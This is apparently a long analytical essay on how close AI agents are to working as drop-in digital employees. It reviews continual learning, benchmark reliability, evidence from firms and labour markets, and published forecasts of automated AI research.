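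One possible remedy is a longer context, which lets a model take more text into account at once. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* reports the Anthropic chief executive's view that the lack of human-style learning is an interesting puzzle but probably does not matter. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute for human thought, a context of a million tokens would hold about four working weeks. That might be enough for the accountant to finish one month's accounts, but by the autumn it would no longer hold what she noticed in March. Every document she read would also take up space.

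Memory files extend the period, because an agent can write notes at the end of one session and read them at the start of the next. Notes should work well for facts, such as which subsidiary books its freight costs a month late. They work less well for taste and judgement, and they can leave out the reason for a decision. Patel found that when Claude Code summarised a session to save space, it would often undo an improvement that he and the agent had worked out.

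A developer could also retrain the model often. In a reply to Patel's essay, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, described a gradual transition in which developers train on recent data every week and eventually every day, using more and more data from real jobs. Ryan Greenblatt, the AI researcher whose formula Kwa borrowed, argued in another reply that this could work much like human learning, in which people notice when something went well or badly and adjust. Models were worse at judging their own results and learned less from each example, but he saw these as differences of degree that were already shrinking.

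Greenblatt also thought that agents in 2025 faced a more basic obstacle to doing most useful work, because they could not match what a human programmer does in three hours. Agents have since become far better at long programming tasks, so failure to learn may now cause a larger share of their remaining problems.

Retraining a model for one person is less efficient than giving it notes, because the retrained version has to run separately, while a company can process many users' requests to a shared model together. A later Dwarkesh Podcast episode puts the loss of efficiency for a single user at more than a hundredfold, but a large firm with many employees and agents could run its own version efficiently. Large employers may therefore get the first AI workers that learn this way.

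Start-ups such as Engram are working on the problem. Engram's founders said in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that models are limited less by raw intelligence than by their ability to understand new and changing circumstances. The founders have an obvious interest in that view, and calling models "always training" doesn't show that the models learn a job as a person would. Notes and long contexts may be enough for a lot of accounting work, where much of what an employee learns can be written down, but they look less adequate for Patel's video editor.

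### Software, unclear goals and other people

Operating software is the missing ability with the clearest sign of progress. When METR compared domains in 2025, agents that used a computer through its screen were roughly two years behind agents that wrote software, but their time horizons were growing about as fast. OSWorld, a paper that introduced a computer-use benchmark, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which better training might fix without making a model more intelligent.

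Around that time, the best agents completed a little over 40% of OSWorld's tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* People completed about 73%, typically in under two minutes each. OpenAI's claims for GPT-6 Astra suggest that developers have since closed much of this gap.

Patel proposed a harder test, in which an AI system does a small company's taxes. The system would collect receipts from websites, email people for missing invoices, ask the owner about doubtful expenses and submit the form. Few benchmarks require an agent to notice that an invoice is missing, let alone get it from someone who doesn't reply.

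Unclear goals were already a weakness in early 2025, when METR's researchers reviewed failed runs and found that agents struggled if they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out information. More recent results are consistent with this but do not isolate the effect of unclear goals. The best model in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* scores 27.4% on 1,749 legal tasks that were devised by lawyers and graded on finished documents such as memos. The best score on the 220 public tasks in Mercor's *GDPval* leaderboard is 79.9%. However, the scoring methods differ, and the legal tasks may demand more expertise.

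There is less evidence on teamwork. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* reports that a group of agent benchmarks covered only 56.5% of work activities. METR points out that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that benchmarks mostly do not test their key skills. Nobody has tracked over time whether agents are getting better at teamwork such as persuading a reluctant head of sales to explain a contract. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task.

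AI agents' ability to notice their own errors has improved most on work that a computer can test. A programming agent can see that its code has failed and try again. On freelance projects, where no such test exists, an automated judge was far too lenient. This weakness also limits learning on the job, because an agent that rates a bad floor plan as good and trains on that rating will learn to produce bad floor plans.

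### Ten skills at once

These abilities might improve gradually and still produce a sudden change. Suppose a job requires ten independent skills and a project succeeds only if all ten work. An agent that is 80% reliable at each skill completes about 11% of its projects (0.8¹⁰), while one that is 95% reliable completes about 60%.

This example's result depends mostly on the assumption that the ten skills succeed or fail independently. But an agent that understands what a client wants is more likely to choose the right files, use the right program and notice a mistake. The table shows what happens if the skills sometimes succeed or fail together.

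| How the skills fail | Success with each skill at 80% | Success with each skill at 95% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 11% | 60% | 49 points |
| Together on half of projects | 45% | 77% | 32 points |
| Always together | 80% | 95% | 15 points |

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is why a single capability index can summarise them. This is some evidence of correlation, but the example depends on whether failures coincide within the same project, which benchmark averages do not show.

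People can also do the parts of a project that an agent does poorly. If an agent has eight skills at 95% and two at 50%, it completes 17% of projects alone. If a colleague handles those two without error, that rises to 66%. The employer gets much of the benefit years before the agent can do the whole job, so the change is smaller when the last two skills improve than the ten-skill example suggests.

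Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested whether AI progress across ordinary work is abrupt. Experienced workers gave more than 60,000 ratings to output from 41 models on over 6,000 kinds of text-based work task. A response counted as a success if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits. In a "crashing wave", models would quickly go from failing nearly all tasks of a certain length to completing nearly all of them, whereas in a "rising tide", success rates would improve gradually on short and long tasks alike.

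The results look much more like a gradual, broad rise than a sudden jump. Making a task ten times longer lowered success from 60% to about 53%, whereas on METR's curve in the earlier reliability table it would fall from 60% to about 18%. Success on tasks that take people 90 minutes rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025, with similar gains at other lengths.

With such a flat curve, a small rise in success looks like a very large gain in time horizon. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of tasks newer models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, while the failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. An employer who needs reliable work would see improvement at the slower pace.

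The study is limited as evidence about jobs because it used GPT-4 to select tasks where AI might save time and gave the models the relevant information in writing. The workers also estimated the task lengths themselves, and errors in those estimates could make the curve look flatter than it is. Even if progress on separate tasks is gradual, whole jobs could still change suddenly if one essential ability arrives last. Mertens told MIT Sloan that many jobs include tasks language models can't do, so he expects companies to reorganise work between people and AI instead of eliminating whole occupations.

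Continual learning is the best candidate for the last missing ability. Patel expects the value of AI to jump when models acquire it, partly because copies doing different jobs could pool what they learn. But he also expects developers to release weak versions early. In a later Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he compares it to learning from examples in a prompt, which appeared with GPT-3 and has been improving since. He argues that human-level learning on the job could take many more years of gradual improvement. Zvi's reply, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, allows for more abrupt change within each task, because once the technology is ready and he works out how to make AI do something, he no longer has to do it himself.

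### Would a drop-in worker make integration unnecessary?

Aschenbrenner had another reason to expect a jump. Companies must do a lot of tedious work to use a weak system, such as connecting it to their records and rewriting their procedures, but a drop-in remote worker would need little of this. He thought such a worker might arrive before companies had finished adapting to weaker systems, so much of the economic benefit would come at once.

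Whether companies would wait for a drop-in worker depends on how soon they expect one. Suppose connecting an agent to a company's accounts costs $60,000 and saves $5,000 a month, so the company recovers its money in a year. If a drop-in worker arrives after six months, the company has lost $30,000 by not waiting. If it takes three years, the company has saved $180,000 for its $60,000. Partial automation therefore pays first unless the drop-in worker is very close. The forecast of a drop-in worker could also partly fulfil itself, because managers who believe it will put off integrating agents, and the eventual change will look more sudden.

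The early integration work may also remain useful, because a drop-in worker could use the same connection to the ledger and would need the same permissions. General-purpose scaffolds such as Claude Cowork make weaker agents easier to install, so a drop-in worker would save less integration work. Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest for small firms with untidy records and no software staff, where a weak agent may never be worth installing.

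### Do gains in programming spread to other jobs?

If the recent gains stayed in programming and mathematics, a rapid acceleration of AI research could leave the accountant's job almost untouched.

METR's comparison of nine benchmarks gives some support to the view that the gains will spread. In mathematics, science questions and software, horizons were doubling every two to six months in 2025. METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but the horizon for Tesla's self-driving software took about 20 months to double. METR also expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, because they are cheap to run and score, and developers can train on similar tasks.

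Results from ordinary office tasks also suggest broad improvement. In the ratings Mertens and colleagues collected, average success ranged only from 49.8% in law to 69.0% for the written work of installation, maintenance and repair jobs. But programming has moved ahead of the rest. Amodei thinks AI progress in general has been within a year or two of what he expected, except that coding has gone faster.

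AI companies are betting that training on enough checkable tasks will produce general skill. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the plan as training models on millions of tasks in thousands of simulated environments so that they learn to keep working for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. Amodei told Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that he expects this training to generalise as it broadens from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks, much as training on text did.

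Patel thinks the companies are throwing away their most valuable data, which come from people using the models at work. He pointed out in his 2025 essay that no collection of recorded computer use compares with the text on the internet. Feedback on long tasks is also slow. A machine can finish 288 five-minute practice problems in a day, but only 12 that take two hours each. In the accountant's job, it may take months to learn whether a decision was right.

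Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If so, developers would have to build practice tasks for one occupation after another, and digital workers would appear gradually. Faster AI research could shorten that process by finding a better way for models to learn. The *AI 2027* writer who answered Patel expected such an innovation, which might otherwise have come in 2032, to arrive within a year of AI mastering programming. But testing whether an agent has learned a job over six months takes six months, no matter how quickly other agents write the code.

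The evidence so far suggests that gains from a strong acceleration in AI research would spread to only some kinds of work. Agents would probably improve at routine accounting well before they learned whom to ask about a contract.

### Karpathy, LeCun and Marcus

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving research, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that artificial general intelligence was a decade away. He considers the problems solvable but difficult, and counts computer use and continual learning among the missing abilities. He also concluded from his work on self-driving cars that each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much effort as the one before.

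The best reply to Karpathy is that the effort he describes could take less time than he expects. In Ord's half-life model, raising the success rate on the same task from 99% to 99.9% requires a time horizon ten times as long, or 3.3 doublings. That takes about two years at METR's original pace of seven months per doubling, and 13 months at four months per doubling. Karpathy's experience would then be a poor guide to software, where progress has been much faster than in driving, though it remains a good guide to jobs in which each mistake has serious consequences and practice is slow.

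Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is a prominent source of the argument that errors compound. Mertens and colleagues cite his 2023 claim that a language model's performance decays exponentially with the number of steps that depend on one another.

The mathematics is correct, but the error rate is not fixed, and agents can recover from some errors by running tests or trying again. METR's longest measured 50% horizon rose from minutes to at least 16 hours in the three years after LeCun made his argument. Zhao's results don't rule out that errors still accumulate within a task, so LeCun may have identified a real problem but underestimated how quickly developers could reduce it.

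Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in 2022 that deep learning was approaching a wall because neural networks are unreliable on unfamiliar cases. He said AI needs to combine them with programs that follow explicit rules. Today's agents do this to some extent by writing programs, running them and checking the output. They have also improved far more since 2022 than his argument suggested. His objection about unfamiliar cases is harder to dismiss, because Sutskever, who helped create the modern approach, describes a similar weakness.

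If the missing abilities require a new approach, it might not take long to find one. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suspects that cost and practicality hold back continual learning more than any technical limit does, and that companies would pursue it harder if their current methods stopped producing gains. Another reader answers that a model built by imitating text cannot become a continual learner through further training on checkable tasks, because it has to learn continually from the start. In that case, developers would have to train new models rather than upgrade the agents that companies already use.

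## What has happened where firms have put AI agents to work?

Programmers who use AI agents produce far more code and somewhat more finished software. In the wider economy, the measured effects on jobs are small, fall mostly on young and junior workers, and are hard to separate from the effects of other causes. The evidence is best for programming because software companies record every change to their code.

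### A company that tried to double its output

Most programmers submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague reviews before they are merged into the main program. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

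The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's share, He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI tools with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, and most of the gain came with months of further use.

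The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows over time. They also treat their own estimate as closer to an upper bound than an industry average, because the company had many new projects and did not limit spending on AI tools.

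The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, or roughly $19 per pull request by the end. That is cheap compared with a programmer's salary, but it excludes the time people spent directing agents and checking their work.

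Much of the new work piled up at code review. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the average reviewer's load roughly doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers commented on 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%, and the median reviewer approved roughly twice as many changes without comment.

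Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, which suggests that the company could do without some of the reviewing it used to do. But the share of changes undone would not reveal slower damage, such as code that nobody on the staff understands well enough to repair.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

Jarred Sumner has described a much faster project, in which he used AI agents to move Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript code outside a web browser, to another programming language. They moved its 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, or almost 49,000 lines a day.

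Translating a program suits agents unusually well. The old version defines what the new one must do, and developers can run the same tests on both. Nobody has to decide which features to build or persuade customers to want them. The case shows how quickly agents can finish a huge job when the goal is settled and a computer can check the result. It is weak evidence about ordinary software work because it is one developer's account with no comparison group. Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, also has an interest in the project's success.

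### From code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code developers write with AI tools reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

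The table shows developers' output after they adopted autocomplete and then both agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version of the software packaged for users.

| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
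| Releases | 1.3× |

Autocomplete and the two kinds of agent together raised the number of commits by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40% and releases by 10%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller rise in releases to the human work between stages, such as reviewing code and deciding what to launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next, which makes them poor substitutes. If the two have equal weight in the formula used earlier for labour and compute, 2.8 times as much AI output with the same human effort raises a stage's output by 24%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%.

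Demand may be another limit. The number of new apps released rose from mid-2025 on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, rose less on Google Play, and changed little on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow on any of the four platforms, and MIT Sloan reports no matching rise in downloads or user reviews. A larger share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience, either because they were worse or because people need time to discover them.

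Some of the gap may close with time. Quartz points out that code can take weeks or months to ship and that autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which doesn't need to attract public users. An agent that improves a company's accounting system could save staff time without adding anything to an app store.

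### Are companies hiring fewer people?

Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, looked for an effect of AI agents on hiring at 1,784 listed American companies. Few companies publish how much they use agents, so they inferred each company's exposure from its share price. They measured the weekly growth in agents' token use on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of AI models, and calculated how much each company's shares tended to rise or fall in weeks when that growth was fast, after allowing for overall market movements.

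A company has high exposure on this measure if its shares do relatively well when use of agents grows quickly. Investors may expect it to profit from agents, including by employing fewer people. Companies with exposure one standard deviation higher had 2.11% lower growth in job advertisements over the following six months, and 3.20% lower growth over nine months.

Borri and colleagues also studied the release of Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025, using exposures measured just before it. Companies with one standard deviation more exposure had 4.73% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months. When the researchers also controlled for exposure to AI in general, the figure was 4.15%, or about 82 fewer advertisements out of 2,006 at an average company. The difference was concentrated in non-senior jobs and was close to zero for senior jobs.

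Before the release, advertising trends did not differ significantly between companies with high and low exposure, which makes the result more credible. But the method assumes that the two groups' trends would have stayed parallel without the release. Anything else that affected the highly exposed companies in late 2025 could have produced the same pattern. Each company's exposure is also estimated from about 26 weekly share returns, and OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI tokens.

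Highly exposed companies were later more likely to mention AI agents in their official filings, which gives the measure some independent support. However, the largest effect on job advertisements was in the health industry, which is surprising if agents are mainly replacing office staff. The study also cannot measure total job losses across the economy, because a worker whom one company does not hire may find a job at another, and a company can advertise less while keeping its existing staff.

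### Young workers and the remote-work explanation

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses payroll records from 25,000 American firms to track employment. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of their work a language model could speed up. Between November 2022 and April 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grew by 2.0% a year in the least exposed.

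Compounded over the whole period, those rates leave young workers' employment in the exposed jobs about 18% lower relative to the least exposed. An August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, the economists whose work the Stanford project extends, found a gap of 19%. The difference is much smaller among workers of all ages, whose employment grew 1.1% a year in the most exposed jobs and 2.0% in the least. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of employment in the sample.

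Agents cannot explain the early part of this gap, which began well before they were widely used. Chatbots or remote work might explain it. Computer jobs are both exposed to AI and easy to do from home, and companies may have cut back on beginners because they are harder to train remotely. In a 2026 study cited in the Stanford report, Lambert and Schindler also found a falling share of junior hiring in AI-exposed jobs, but exposure to remote work could account for it. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, however, still found their result after controlling for remote work.

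Evidence from Denmark gives another reason for caution. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern there, but changes within firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI were the main cause, firms that encouraged its use should have cut back more. But the Stanford researchers found that young workers fared worse in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude, and found no such pattern where people mostly work alongside it, as we would expect if AI were replacing junior work.

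Economists could separate the explanations by comparing in-person jobs that are exposed to AI with remote jobs where AI is of little use. If beginners' prospects worsened only in the remote jobs, AI would be the less likely cause.

### Freelancers feel it first

A client who no longer needs a freelancer can stop posting projects, so freelance markets should react before employment does. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork told investors early in the year that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. The data company Vollna found that postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories in 2025, with drops of 32% in writing and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

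Agents that deliver complete projects probably caused little of this. In early 2026, the best of them completed about 4% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The simpler explanation, which Huxiu also gives, is that clients now use a chatbot to translate a document or write a product description themselves. A weak economy could also reduce postings, though it would not obviously affect beginners most.

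Demand has grown for some kinds of work. Upwork (2026) reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell 13%. Earnings rose 22% in professional services where experts use AI in their own field. In November, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours.

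Both companies benefit from that conclusion, since OpenAI sells the AI and Upwork earns money when clients hire people to use it. The comparison doesn't show that adding AI makes a project larger, because clients may mention AI mainly in projects that were already large and technical. Expertise may even be losing some of its value. Research on nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers, described in UCLA Anderson Review, suggests that AI has made them more interchangeable, so strong credentials give less of an advantage.

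### How widely do companies use AI?

Measured adoption depends heavily on which companies a survey covers and what it counts as use. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same US Census Bureau question, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. At that pace, it would take more than four and a half years to reach half of all firms. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, also from August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier.

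Those who already use agents are using them much more. OpenRouter's customers used about 200 times as many tokens for agents in September 2026 as a year earlier, and agents' share of all tokens used on OpenRouter rose from 8.5% to 76.8%. However, token use doesn't measure how much work the agents completed, and some of the increase may have come from new customers.

Financial results have changed less. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37% in McKinsey's survey. Nick Bloom, a Stanford economist who advises Upwork, said most firms in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives reported little measurable impact. The Stanford project found no shift in total factor productivity growth, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital cannot explain.

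### Weak systems or slow organisations?

Slow adoption could mean that agents cannot yet do the work, or that they can but companies have not yet given them access, trained staff or changed their procedures. Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, gave evidence for both in an interview, *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026). She said that clients' agents had been posting advertisements to hire people for tasks the agents could not complete, and that 63% of clients named a lack of AI skills as the main obstacle to adopting AI.

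Some observations would help to tell the two apart.

| Observation | If agents are too weak | If organisations are too slow |
|---|---|---|
| A company gets a much better model and changes nothing else | Finished work rises soon afterwards | Finished work hardly changes |
| Managers judge work without knowing whether an agent or a colleague did it | They reject much more of the agent's work | They accept both about equally often |
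| A new company builds its procedures around agents | It still needs about as many staff as its rivals | It needs far fewer staff |
| A company stops checking a random sample of agents' work | More serious errors get through | Few more errors get through |

He and colleagues tried to measure the effect of better models, but could not separate it from the effect of the company's growing use of AI. A made-up release date they tested in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases.

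Their comparison of old and new code is more informative. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The developers worked for the same company, with the same tools and the same target, so organisational reluctance is unlikely to explain the difference. Agents probably struggled with the old code or the older technology it used. Epoch AI also tested six models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees, which also suggests that the models were not capable enough.

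However, the same company's experience with review suggests organisations can be slow too. People had been checking nearly every change, and when the company let AI take over much of the checking, the share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise. The company did not choose at random which changes people would stop checking, so they may have kept reviewing the risky ones.

An accounting firm could run a better test at the end of each month. It would give an agent the same access to ledgers and email as a new employee, have the agent and an accountant separately prepare the accounts for the same subsidiaries, and ask a partner to review both sets without knowing who prepared which. The firm would also need to record how often the agent asked for help, because an agent that matched the accountant only because a colleague kept answering its questions would not yet be a digital worker.

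## When do forecasters expect it, and how good is their record?

Published forecasts for something like a digital worker range from 2027 to about 2050. Few of them are about a system that could do the accountant's job and no more. Some are about AI research, a single occupation, and others are about AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly everything, far more than an employer needs.

The most detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company releases a cheap version of its best model in July 2027, and it can work as a remote employee. Forecasters usually give a median, the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, one of the authors, says the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median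 when the group began writing. By publication, the scenario's dates were earlier than the authors' medians, though still close to what most of them considered the most likely date.

Surveys give later dates. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May 2026 survey of a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments). Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines the predictions of nearly 2,000 people on its main question about general AI. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, gives his own odds in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. The newest forecast in the table is from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which the AI Futures Project published five days after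 METR's report on Anthropic.

| Forecast and when made | Event | Compared with a digital worker | Date or probability | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | A company releases a cheap AI remote worker | Very close | July 2027 | One scenario, not a median |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team | One occupation only | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
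| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | Harder | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| OpenAI, restated November 2026 | An automated AI researcher | One occupation only | March 2028 | A company target, with no probability |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | Easier | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | Harder in part, since it includes robotics | October 2032 | None |
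| Astral Codex Ten, June 2026 | AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Very close | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | None |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Artificial general intelligence, including agents that work like employees | Close | About a decade | None |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Harder, since it includes physical work | 50% by 2047 | No major disruption to science |
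| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Harder | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Counts only futures in which it arrives before 2100 |

### How much comes from definitions?

AI Impacts' survey shows how much the wording of a question matters. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every *occupation*. The combined answers put a 50% chance on tasks by 2047 and on occupations by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so different beliefs in the two groups can't explain the 69-year gap.

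The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 is the halfway point only if most of the panel would agree that such a system exists before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. The chance of arrival by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the date with even odds is later. But an employer doesn't need a system in the top tenth of every profession, and a merely competent digital worker could arrive much earlier without contradicting the panel.

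The easier of two Metaculus questions requires an AI system to pass an exam and play an old video game, among other tasks. The harder one requires a robot to assemble a model car. The forecast dates are four years apart, and neither question requires an AI system to hold a job.

Alexander's median is 2034, while the AI Futures Project gives about even odds before 2028 to a harder event, the automation of all white-collar work. Their definitions therefore don't explain the gap, most of which comes from when they made their forecasts. Alexander wrote in June that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, so the two forecasts are not independent. He also said he preferred Eli Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's earlier ones, but Lifland has since moved his median for automated AI research about three years earlier. Alexander might therefore give an earlier date today.

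### A pilot survey on compressed progress

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why people disagree about the research feedback loop. They asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow at least three times as fast in some two-year period before 2029 as it did from 2018 to 2024 (METR, 2025).

| Event | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
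|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

Both groups thought the acceleration was plausible but unlikely. They thought post-training was the most likely source of faster progress and did not expect physical compute to grow much faster. Evidence that AI could outperform people on month-long research projects would bring the two groups' estimates close together, mainly because the superforecasters would more than double theirs. Evidence that AI could outperform people on day-long tasks would change the estimates little, since many in both groups already expected that by 2027.

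The groups disagreed far more about the consequences, including extreme events such as a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. Both groups raised their estimates when asked to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but this did not close the gap. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, which they expected to transform energy use. Superforecasters were split on whether it implied artificial general intelligence, and they doubted that energy use would be transformed because they expected physical limits and human intervention to hinder the change.

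There were only 18 participants, so the medians could shift a lot if one or two changed their minds. Experts qualified through research or forecasting experience in AI, and METR says they do not represent the field as a whole. The pattern of disagreement is the useful finding, because the groups could agree about faster research and still differ at least 36-fold on how it would affect the world.

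The pilot's question will soon be partly settled, because a two-year period that ends before 2029 must begin by January 2027. If progress in 2027 were twice as fast as in 2018–2024, progress in 2028 would have to be four times as fast for the two years to average three times that earlier pace. METR estimates a doubling for Anthropic, but it uses a later baseline and covers only one company's benchmark scores, so the estimate does not show how close the industry is to the threefold threshold.

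### Revisions after METR's report

Lifland's median forecast for an AI system that could replace a laboratory's human researchers moved from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo had given such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and he now also thinks 2027 is likely.

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The August update changed little.

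Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the automated researcher in November:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Existing forecasting model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's skill at choosing research directions and experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift for each extra point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
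| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent. Several use Anthropic's figures, and the earliest date depends directly on METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. Lifland and colleagues use a speed-up from AI alone of 1.7, which corresponds to an overall factor of 2. METR would not be surprised by an overall factor of 1.3 or 3. If AI supplied 80% of an increase from 1 to 3, the pace without AI would be 1.4, and the speed-up from AI alone would be 3 / 1.4, or about 2.1. The same calculation gives about 1.2 for an overall factor of 1.3.

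The model behind the February date also has a poor recent record. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version gave under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Keeping only the simulations that reached this speedup is a reasonable use of new evidence if the model is sound, but if it is wrong about how AI speeds up research, those simulations may have matched METR's figure for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion.

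Still, most of the case for an early date doesn't depend on the feedback loop getting stronger. Three of the methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, and they give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. If recent trends continue, moderate disagreement about the loop may therefore change the forecast date for an automated researcher by only a year or so, though it matters more for what happens after that.

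In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. She calculates that if research depends equally on labour and compute for experiments, the doubling requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she guesses that the present figure is about ten. This is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff reported, but it depends on uncertain exponents, and the weights Greenblatt suggested give a smaller number. A naive extrapolation, in which each gain speeds up the next, gives superintelligence within a year.

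In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of an automated AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under". Assuming nobody slows down, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks some people overreacted to METR's report after paying too little attention to what the companies had been reporting for months.

The disagreement over the loop began before METR's report. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a workshop where some participants saw automating AI research as a route to rapid acceleration, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. METR's findings support the first group, but only on the size of the speed-up so far.

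### How long from ability to ordinary jobs?

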